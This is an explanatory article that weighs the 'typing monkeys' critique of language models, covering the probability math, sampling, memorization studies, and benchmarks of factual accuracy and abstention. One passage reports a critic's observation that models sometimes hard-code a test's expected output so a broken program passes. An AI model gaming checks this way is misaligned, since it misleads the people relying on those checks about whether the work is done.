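# The "monkeys with typewriters" critique and whether large language models can produce reliable output

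## The typing-monkey comparison and how language models write

A large language model is a computer program that writes one short piece of text at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations and chooses one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because the choice usually involves a random draw, critics have compared these systems to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys that typed for long enough would eventually produce something good, but they wouldn't recognize it, and someone else would have to read through everything to find it. If the comparison holds, a language model can produce correct answers and still be a poor source of them, because its user has to check independently which ones are correct.

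### The infinite monkey theorem

The comparison borrows from a result in probability theory. A monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any text one cares to name, the works of Shakespeare included. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the keyboard has K keys, all equally likely, and the target text is n characters long. A block of n keystrokes then matches the target with probability 1/Kⁿ. Cut the monkey's output into x such blocks, and the chance that none of them matches is

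(1 − 1/Kⁿ)ˣ

Yale Scientific's *Sorry, Shakespeare* gives the formula, for a typewriter with thirty keys, for the chance that a text has not appeared after x blocks of random keystrokes. This chance shrinks toward zero as x grows, because each further block multiplies it by a fraction slightly below one. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare* works through the word "banana" on 52 keys, one for each capital and small letter. Six random keystrokes spell it about once in 20 billion tries, and after ten billion keystrokes the chance that it has appeared is around 40 percent.

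The theorem requires that the keystrokes be independent of one another and that every text have a positive chance of being typed. If the typewriter has no "e" key, *Hamlet* never appears, however long the monkey types. Without independence, a monkey could pick its first key at random and then hit the same key forever. Every letter would have a chance at the start, but the monkey would never type "banana". Real monkeys come fairly close to this. In 2002, researchers from the University of Plymouth left a keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo for seven weeks and got five pages, almost all of them the letter S. The theorem doesn't require every key to be equally likely. A monkey that favors "a" may well reach "banana" sooner, as *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) points out.

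The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the typing monkeys in 1913, in an article on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motion of very many particles. He imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day for a year and producing exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. The context suggests that he meant this as an example of something absurdly improbable, to show that a visible violation of the laws of statistical mechanics is even less likely. He later put the idea into a maxim: "Events with a sufficiently small probability never occur." Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, reads the passage in nearly the opposite way, as stressing that whatever is possible eventually happens.

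The proof takes the target text as given, which matters more for the AI debate than the size of the numbers. Whoever inspects the blocks already has a copy of *Hamlet* to compare them with. Without that copy, the monkeys' output is nearly useless, even if *Hamlet* is in it somewhere. Jorge Luis Borges saw this in his 1939 essay "The Total Library", which describes a library of everything the monkeys would eventually write. It would hold its own complete catalogue and also a proof that the catalogue is wrong, and a visitor could not tell from the books which to believe.

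### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than single letters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands. To write, the model takes in all the text so far (the user's request plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

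Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting known as the temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose, with invented numbers, that at temperature 1 the model gives "Canberra" 80 percent, "Sydney" 15 percent and "Melbourne" 5 percent. Roughly one answer in seven will then be "Sydney". At temperature 0.5 the three figures become about 96, 3 and 0.4 percent. At temperature 2 they flatten out to 59, 26 and 15.

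As the temperature approaches zero, the random draw disappears and the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-k sampling, limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. Reducing the randomness does not by itself make the text true. If the model had given "Sydney" the 80 percent, greedy decoding would write "Sydney" every time.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use this product to measure how readily a model reproduces a book, and they show how quickly it falls as passages get longer. If every token has a 90 percent probability, a model produces a 50-token passage word for word about 0.5 percent of the time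 and a 100-token passage 0.0027 percent of the time. These are the odds of one exact wording, but a question may have many acceptable answers.

The probabilities come from training. According to UBC's *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed describing language by the chance of the next word in 1948, and the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed the notion of a sentence's probability as useless. The amount of data and computing power has grown since then. A modern model contains an enormous number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its scores. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had 175 billion of them (Vahanwala, 2025, *On Generative AI*), and later versions have more.

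In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and has it predict each next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text continues with "Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 80 percent has an error of 0.22, and one that gave it 5 percent has an error of 3.0. Pretraining measures success against the text even when the text is wrong, so a document that names Sydney as Australia's capital raises the probability of "Sydney".

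After pretraining alone, a model continues documents and has no habit of answering questions. Post-training gives it that habit through several steps, which developers combine in different ways. They train the model on example requests with good responses. They also collect judgments about which of two responses is better, often from people and sometimes from other models, and train the model to produce the preferred kind. The preferred response is not always correct, so this step makes the output more useful but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

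Reinforcement learning on checked answers ties a model's output more directly to correctness. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a machine can verify, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. The model generates a batch of attempts, each usually with long written working before the answer, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This process repeats over many problems. The checker is used during training, and there may be none when the finished model answers a user.

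These stages change the probabilities a model computes, but not the procedure it uses to write. A model that has gone through all of them still computes probabilities, picks a token, and repeats. Many systems also let a model run programs or search the web, and they add the results to the text the model reads before it picks its next token.

### Who has made the comparison, and what they meant

The most widely read version of the comparison appeared in The New York Times on 3 January 2025, in Alexander Nazaryan's *Could Monkeys Really Type All of Shakespeare?* The article reported a calculation by two Australian researchers, Stephen Woodcock and Jay Falletta, of what a finite number of monkeys could type before the universe ends. Woodcock and Falletta had remarked, with little elaboration, that the monkey problem might be relevant to debates about AI. Nazaryan wrote that just as the monkeys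 will never produce *Twelfth Night* without superhuman editors watching them, increasingly powerful AI will need "increasingly intensive human input and oversight". That sentence is his own, and the people he interviewed were making somewhat different points.

One of them was Eric Werner, who runs the Oxford Advanced Research Foundation. He had stated a general principle in a 1994 paper about ants: "Complex structures can only be generated by more complex structures." Werner holds that it applies to both typing monkeys and language models. This is a claim about what a simple process can produce at all, so it is much stronger than saying that someone has to sort the results. It is also in tension with a remark in the same article by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who said that the monkeys could get somewhere if each round built on what the last one got right.

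The other was Jesse Anderson, an American programmer who ran a simulation of typing monkeys in 2011. Anderson spoke of the need for "real-world limitation" and thought the large open question was "when or if AI will understand what it is writing". His simulation illustrates the critics' point well. *A few million monkeys (yawn)*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, explains that the program generated random strings of nine characters, compared each with the works of Shakespeare, and ticked off any stretch that matched. The post dismisses the project as nonsense. The program could recover Shakespeare's works because it already had them on file, and the random generation contributed almost nothing.

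Stephen Diehl's *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* applies the image to programming. It criticizes the belief that enough computing power, running enough "stochastic code monkeys" in parallel, will match the best human programmers on any problem. Diehl complains that models invent functions that don't exist and leave placeholders in critical places, and that a model asked to repair a program that fails a test will often hard-code the output the test expects instead of fixing the fault. This last problem matters for any scheme that relies on checking, because the altered program passes the check.

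Diehl still recommends the tools to experienced engineers who supervise them closely and use strict type systems and other automatic safeguards. The essay's assessments of particular products cover 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

Other writers use the monkeys more favorably. Chambers argues in *Infinite Monkeys* that applying more computation to a problem now works, provided that software consists of generated code plus a verifier. The paper *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took its name from the same idea of making many attempts at one problem. Cooper and colleagues use "monkey at the typewriter" more narrowly, for a model reproducing a passage by luck without having memorized it, and they deny that language models resemble monkeys putting out random tokens. Yale Scientific also contrasts the monkeys with modern AI, which is "not guided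 purely by chance", but leaves open whether the results are closer to random typing or to human thought.

Two other complaints are easy to confuse with this one. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in 1938 that accident cannot produce art, so a random text would not be a literary work even if it matched one letter for letter. Kontoyiannis connects this objection with current arguments over AI art, but it concerns the value of a text, not the accuracy of its statements. The phrase "stochastic parrot", which dates from 2021, is mainly about whether a model's words mean anything to it. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

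### The argument in five premises

None of these writers lays out a complete argument, but their remarks fit together into one, called here the typing-monkey argument. The wording is a reconstruction, and probably no single critic would agree with all of it.

1. Chance determines the text.
2. Each step can go wrong, and errors accumulate.
3. Nothing in the process tracks truth, so falsehoods are unavoidable.
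4. The process cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones, so selection must come from outside.
5. A producer that needs outside selection is fundamentally unreliable.

"Chance" can mean two things here. It can mean that each step involves a random draw, which is true of any model running with sampling switched on. Or it can mean that the draw alone determines what gets written, which is true of the monkey. The comparison would be a strong criticism of language models only in this second sense. The claim that errors accumulate also assumes that later steps can't repair a wrong one. This is true of a typist who never looks back, and experiments can test whether it is true of a model.

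The claim about truth gets its support from pretraining, which scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. The claim has two parts, that the model contains nothing that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and that it must therefore produce falsehoods. The second part can be true even if the first is false, because a model might carry a good deal of information about what is true and still be bound to err sometimes.

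The argument depends most on selection. Even if chance plays only a small part in what models write and their errors mostly don't accumulate, a critic could still say that users must sort good output from bad because a model cannot recognize its own mistakes. The first three premises are best read as reasons to expect this inability. They aren't strictly needed if there is direct evidence of it, and direct evidence against it would weaken the argument more than any calculation about monkeys.

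Unlike the others, the last premise is about what should count as reliable, so measurements of a language model can't establish it on their own. Someone who judges only the producer may accept it easily, but someone who judges the producer and checker together will want to know how good the checker is and what it costs to run.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who use the monkey comparison also differ in how much they conclude from it. The strongest conclusion is that no language model can produce reliable output on any task without a checker. A single well-measured task on which unchecked answers meet a demanding standard would refute it.

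A more modest conclusion is that, however good a model is, the way it writes doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. This holds whether the error rate is one in ten or one in ten million, so it doesn't settle whether checking is worth the time. Evidence of a low error rate cannot refute it either, because only a proof covering the individual answer could do that.

The weakest conclusion is that today's systems need checking on many tasks. Whether it is true depends on the date, the task and how serious a mistake would be, and a new model can make it false for work where it used to be true. Diehl's advice to programmers requires only this conclusion. Nazaryan's sentence about oversight is harder to classify because it predicts that the need for human input will grow as the systems become more powerful. That trend does not follow from the five premises, even if they are all true.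 A critic defending it would need another premise, such as that people give riskier work to stronger models or that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

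## Random typing compared with a model's choice of words

A monkey at a typewriter and a language model with sampling switched on both pick each symbol at random. But "random" only means that the outcome isn't certain beforehand. A lottery and a loaded die are both random, though their odds differ. Whether chance determines the text depends on the odds, which are very different for the monkey and the model.

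### Uniform and learned probabilities

In most versions of the theorem, the monkey is equally likely to hit any key at every stroke, whatever came before. A language model samples from a learned distribution in which the probabilities are very unequal and depend on the text so far. For example, "Canberra" may have an 80 percent chance after "The capital of Australia is" and almost none after "Preheat the oven to".

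Entropy measures how much a draw leaves to chance. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A uniform draw from 30 keys has 4.9 bits, and a uniform draw from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 15. The invented probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne (80, 15 and 5 percent) come to only 0.9 bits. Real values can be lower still. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, ran an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found an average entropy of 0.11 bits per token. The model gave the actual next token a probability of about 99 percent on average, so the draw had almost nothing left to decide.

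A model at an extremely high temperature would behave like the monkey, as Cooper and colleagues note, but nobody uses one that way. At ordinary settings, random sampling alone can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, such as "Sydney", but it chooses among a few continuations that training has already made likely.

### How far uniform typing gets

The calculation behind Nazaryan's newspaper article shows how little uniform typing can achieve. Woodcock and Falletta, in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, assume a keyboard with 30 keys and a chimpanzee that presses one key per second, day and night, for a working life of a billion seconds (a little over 30 years). They keep the population at its present 200,000 or so until the universe runs down, which they put at 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. A text of L characters takes about 30ᴸ keystrokes on average. If M chimpanzees press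 N keys each, the chance that none of them types it is roughly

exp(−MN / 30ᴸ)

One chimpanzee has about a 5 percent chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime. For the 23-character phrase "I chimp, therefore I am", the chance falls to about 10⁻²⁵, although the whole population would almost certainly type it before the end of the universe. The chance that any chimpanzee ever types the children's book *Curious George*, which has around 1,800 words, is about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³.

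The total supply of about 6.4 × 10¹¹² keystrokes is enough, by the same formula, for a text of only about 76 characters. A trillion trillion times as many chimpanzees would add just 16 more.

### The chance of one particular passage

If each of 30 keys is equally likely at every keystroke, the chance of typing a given 200-character passage (two or three sentences) in a single attempt is 30⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹⁵.

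Kontoyiannis asks how much better an "educated monkey" would do, one that still types at random but produces only statistically typical English. The answer depends on the entropy of English, recently estimated at 0.863 bits per character from how well the language model Mistral 7B compresses text. This gives about 2 to the power 0.863L typical texts of L characters, all roughly equally likely, so the monkey has about a 10⁻⁵² chance of typing a given 200-character passage. At human typing speed, it would need about three hours to produce "To be or not to be", compared with 4.2 × 10¹⁷ years for a monkey typing uniformly at random on 27 keys. The educated monkey would still need 10⁴²'²⁷⁷ years to type *Hamlet*.

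Cooper and colleagues measured such probabilities directly, on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They fed 100 tokens from a book through the model, took the probability it gave each of the last 50 based on the tokens before it, and multiplied those 50 probabilities together. The result is the chance that the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. One pass through the model yields all the probabilities for a 100-token stretch, so the researchers could measure chances far too small to observe by generating text and waiting for a match.

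A passage counted as memorized if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, far exceeded this on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages it had at least a 50 percent chance of producing cover 43 percent of the book, and those with at least a 1 percent chance cover 91 percent. This is unusual, as the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the 200 books.

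To check whether luck could explain the high figures, the researchers ran the same procedure on books the models could not have seen. One was Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, published in April 2025, nine months after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. The copyright notice scored highly, as it would in any book. Of about 62,000 passages, only one other reached even 10⁻¹⁴ percent, or one chance in 10 quadrillion. This was true even when the model was given the preceding 800 tokens.

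Fifty tokens of English come to roughly 200 characters, so the figures can stand side by side.

| How the text is produced | Which text | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform typing on 30 keys | Any given 200 characters | 10⁻²⁹⁵ |
| Uniform draws from 32,000 tokens | Any given 50 tokens | 10⁻²²⁵ |
| Kontoyiannis's educated monkey | A typical 200-character passage | 10⁻⁵² |
| Llama 3.1 70B, novel published after training | The likeliest of about 62,000 passages | 10⁻¹⁶ |
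| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | Passages covering 43 percent of the book | 0.5 or more |

The figure for the new novel is the highest among 62,000 passages, so it is a poor guide to how likely an ordinary passage was. Some passages had no chance at all under the sampling rule used. Cooper and colleagues call even the most likely passage a "monkey at the typewriter" event, but the model was still some 279 orders of magnitude more likely to produce it than a monkey typing at random.

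All these figures are for one exact wording, which is rarely what a user wants. The chance of a satisfactory answer is the sum of the chances of every text that would do, and a novelist's next paragraph has countless reasonable alternatives. But even if any of the roughly 10⁵² typical English passages of 200 characters would do, uniform typing would produce one with a chance of only about 10⁻²⁴³. A monkey would almost never type even a readable false statement of that length, so a process that writes plausible nonsense must be very different from uniform typing.

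### Writing a book without a random draw

Even a model that has memorized a book is unlikely to recite it under ordinary sampling. Mudireddy and colleagues point out that if each token has a 99 percent chance of matching the original, the output will on average stray from it after about 100 tokens. Cooper and colleagues avoided this by using beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel, without random draws. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its output back to it so that it would continue. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading each time.

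The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. Running the same program again produces the same text. The researchers stress that this is an extreme case, but it refutes the claim that chance alone determines what a language model writes.

### The monkey and the toothpick

Crediting the prompt with everything is also a mistake. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because ChatGPT could reproduce long passages from its articles. Three days later, the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint in a blog post, which *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) reprints. Cowen wrote that if you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point and convert the length to binary and then to English, "you can find any message you want", including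 the lead article in that day's Times. In his analogy, the choice of where to measure is the "prompt", so by the newspaper's logic it should sue the toothpick company.

Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model isn't a neutral tool of this kind. Training leaves information about particular texts in its parameters, so it produces some outputs far more readily than others.

Cooper and colleagues contrast the monkey image with the toothpick image. What the monkey types next doesn't depend on anything already on the page. In the toothpick image, the right prompt fully determines the output, and this should work just as well for an article the model has never seen. The measurements fit neither image. Longer openings raised the probability of many passages from memorized books, but no opening they tried brought any of the new novel's original text near the 0.1 percent threshold.

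Their experiment doesn't rule out every version of Cowen's argument. The prompts were always the book's own preceding text. A user who pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a copy will usually get one, whether or not the model saw it in training. But that user has supplied the article, just as the person measuring the toothpick must already know the message and the person checking the monkeys' output must already have a copy of *Hamlet*. The *Harry Potter* result is different because the researchers supplied only a few words and some chapter headings, and the rest of the book came from the model.

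### When more attempts don't help

The infinite monkey theorem covers only texts that have some chance of appearing, as the example of the typewriter without an "e" showed. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary meets this condition in theory, but common sampling rules break it. Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40, which allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. For the Llama 1 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this excludes the other 31,960. If any token in a passage ranks 41st or lower at its step, the model will never produce that passage from that prompt, however many times it is run. The researchers often found such passages, both in new books and in training books that the models had not memorized. Greedy decoding is stricter still, since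 it allows only one text per prompt.

Cooper and colleagues also argue that if every token has probability 1/32,000, the probability of a 72-token passage is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. This argument is weaker because a model draws one token at a time and can write the passage without calculating the whole passage's probability.

Excluding low-ranked tokens is mostly useful, because most of them are nonsense. But it can also exclude a correct answer, and trying again with the same prompt and settings won't help unless another wording of that answer is still possible. A monkey typing at random forever would eventually type every text, including those the model can never produce.

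### Searching where people have already written

Brett Wick, a professor of mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis, calls the monkey comparison "both right and badly misleading" in his May 2026 essay *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*. He was responding to a proof by an OpenAI model that settled an open question about distances between points in the plane. Wick accepts that generating many candidate arguments and discarding the failures resembles waiting for monkeys. But a true monkey is equally likely to type any string, which makes the search hopeless. A model trained on the mathematical literature generates continuations that look like mathematics, using the proof patterns and analogies in that literature, so earlier mathematicians have in effect already narrowed its search.

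Mudireddy and colleagues proved that, as a model's output gets longer, its average negative log probability per token almost always settles close to the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled from. Texts with this property form the model's "typical set". As long as the model favors some sentences over others, this set is a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts of the same length. Long samples from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B matched the theorem's prediction. An article from *Harper's Magazine* fell well outside the Llama model's typical set, so sampling from such a narrow set can also miss good writing.

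Wick also tried a publicly available model on a hard open problem. When simply asked to solve it, the model surveyed the literature and pointed out that the problem was open. Wick then told it to work like a research mathematician, by proposing lemmas and looking for where standard methods fail. The model began to suggest strategies, and over several runs it kept returning to the same reformulation of the problem. A monkey's separate runs of typing would have nothing in common, so this is informal evidence that the random draws weren't determining the result. Wick had no idea whether the reformulation was any good, and says it may be a dead end.

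The essay ends by cautioning that some problems yield to a new combination of known methods, while others may need an idea that no search through existing mathematics can reach. The distinction is reasonable, but it has become harder to say which problems are of the second kind. In September 2026, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) noted an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. That summer, Anthropic's model Fable also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports one opinion that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have located it.

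### Do complex texts need a more complex source?

Werner's principle holds that only more complex structures can generate complex ones. If it were true and applied to language models, the details of sampling would be irrelevant. Whether it is true depends on what "complex" means. One precise measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. By this measure, the typing monkey is a counterexample. A few lines of code that press keys at random will almost always produce a long text that no program much shorter than the text can reproduce. That text is worthless, but it is about as complex as a text of its length can be.

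A program that uses no random input and prints a single text can't be shorter than that text's Kolmogorov complexity, because the program is itself a description of the text. A language model easily meets this requirement. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a 304-page novel is less than one megabyte of plain text. If size is any guide to complexity, the model is far more complex than anything it is likely to write.

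Werner may instead have meant organized or useful structure, which random letters lack. Evolution is an obvious problem for that version of the principle, since mutation and natural selection have produced intricate organisms from much simpler ones. Werner could reply that the environment supplied the missing complexity, but the same could be said of a language model's training text, which contains a large part of what people have written. On either reading, the principle is no reason to think that a model can't write something complex and correct.

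### Probable text and true text

So the premise that chance determines the text is true only in the weak sense that sampling involves a random draw at each step. The model draws from probabilities it learned from text, and probable text isn't necessarily true. Some of the highest probabilities that Cooper and colleagues measured were for fictional sentences about a school for wizards. The theorem about typical sets also holds whether the output is good or bad. Some of the very long texts that Mudireddy and colleagues generated were typical even though they were repetitive and ungrammatical. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an output is correct either, since a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as an insight.

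## What reliable means and how often unchecked output is wrong

Text that training has made probable can still be false. How often it is false depends partly on what one counts. Someone who calls a language model unreliable may mean that it gets too many answers wrong, that its answers change from day to day, that it sounds equally sure of everything, or that a rare mistake could do serious damage. A system can have any of these faults without the others, but the last premise of the typing-monkey argument uses one word for all of them.

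### Accuracy and consistency

Average accuracy is the share of attempts that come out right. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving any task in some large set, and a user runs each task eight times, with every attempt independent of the others. The chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.99999999

The same system therefore scores 90 percent, 43 percent or almost exactly 100 percent, depending on the measure. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the share on which all k are right. Someone with a good checker can throw away the failures, so they care mostly about coverage. A company whose chatbot handles the same refund request from eight customers needs all eight handled correctly, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

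Real attempts are rarely independent. Another system might always solve 90 percent of tasks and always fail the other 10 percent. Its average accuracy, pass@8 and pass^8 would all be 90 percent. Running a task again would not help, but users could at least learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of repeatability separately from accuracy. If pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, their "outcome consistency" is the average over all tasks of

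(2pₜ − 1)²

This comes to 0.64 for the system with independent attempts and 1 for the one with fixed strengths and weaknesses. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

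1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, c̄_b is their average confidence and ȳ_b is the share that were right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 1.

Calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. A model that answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 100 answers to distrust. A second model also gets 900 right, but it assigns 99 percent confidence to 900 answers, of which 891 are right, and 9 percent to the other 100, of which 9 are right. It is equally well calibrated, and its confidence also separates good answers from bad ones, an ability called discrimination.

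If the second model says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low, it gives 891 right answers and 9 wrong ones and leaves 100 questions unanswered. Abstaining removes 91 errors but also 9 correct answers. The first model could only abstain at random, which would remove right answers nine times as often as wrong ones. A model therefore needs discrimination to abstain sensibly, and the fourth premise of the typing-monkey argument amounts to claiming that models have no discrimination.

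### Severity and guarantees

None of these measures distinguishes a misspelled name from a deleted database. Engineers in safety-critical fields set limits on severe failures specifically. Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest industrial safety level, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to stay below 10⁻⁵, and the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under such limits, a system may fail fairly often as long as its failures are minor or reversible.

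An average also hides how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent violates a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the product from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25 and the most severe as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation of the worst kind on 1 percent. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures would obscure rare disasters.

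Guaranteed correctness is a property of a single answer, not a rate. It requires a proof, or something like one, that the answer can't be wrong.

### Facts from memory

The clearest measurements of unchecked output come from tests in which a model answers short factual questions without searching the web. These tests can count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. One of the newest is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and loses nothing for declining. The net score ranges from −100 to 100.

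Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. The other 10 percent were partial answers and refusals. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or 69 percent, which is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that were false.

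Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If A is the percentage right and W the percentage wrong, then A − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − A), so A is about 59 and W about 5.

Wizwand's benchmark page *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results for several OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions. The page's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of all questions that a model answered wrongly.

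| Model | Test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | SimpleQA | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o3 | SimpleQA | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 |

Rounding makes the Gemini row add up to 101. The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

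The two small OpenAI models at the bottom show the value of abstention. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model because it almost never declined to answer.

Whether Claude or Gemini did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini was right on about 93 percent of the questions it answered fully, and Claude on about 76 percent of those it answered fully, but Claude gave more correct answers in total. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini is the better choice. Someone who plans to check every answer may well prefer Claude.

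A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can easily get one by refusing to answer. On *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1 percent), but this tiny model presumably declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent on the new version is more impressive, though its absence from the top three net scores means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

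The scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as right. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version of the test. The October 2026 revision then dropped questions that had become too easy. Memorized test questions don't seem to explain the results, since across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

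These tests don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because their makers picked hard questions. The same is true of SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Google derived from SimpleQA. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original questions were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering partly targeted three newer models. A model that gets 20 percent of these questions wrong could have a far lower error rate on the questions people usually ask.

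Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, also found that results depend heavily on the instructions. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in their accuracy under those conditions mostly reflect how often they guess. After trying nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch AI began adding a note in August 2026 that the test was "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. Refusals fell from an average of 15 percent to under 1 percent.

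That change makes sense for measuring what a model can recall, but the results no longer show whether the model abstains sensibly. It also means that the rate of false statements isn't a fixed property of a model, since a sentence in the prompt can change it a great deal, as can a developer's choices in training. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions of this kind and gives more right and more wrong answers, which results in a slightly lower net score.

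### What search adds

Most chatbots in use can search the web, so they can look up answers instead of recalling them. This should help a great deal with SimpleQA's questions, whose short answers are mostly online. Wizwand lists a best score of 91.5 percent on SimpleQA for systems with tools, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5 without browsing. This isn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that search accounts for the whole difference.

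Even at 91.5 percent, about one answer in twelve fails. Search also introduces errors, because a page may be out of date or wrong, and a model may misread it or cite it for something it doesn't contain. The user sees a link whether or not the answer is right. A link to the right page saves a lot of time for users who check, but users who don't click may be falsely reassured by a link to the wrong one.

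### Audits of news answers

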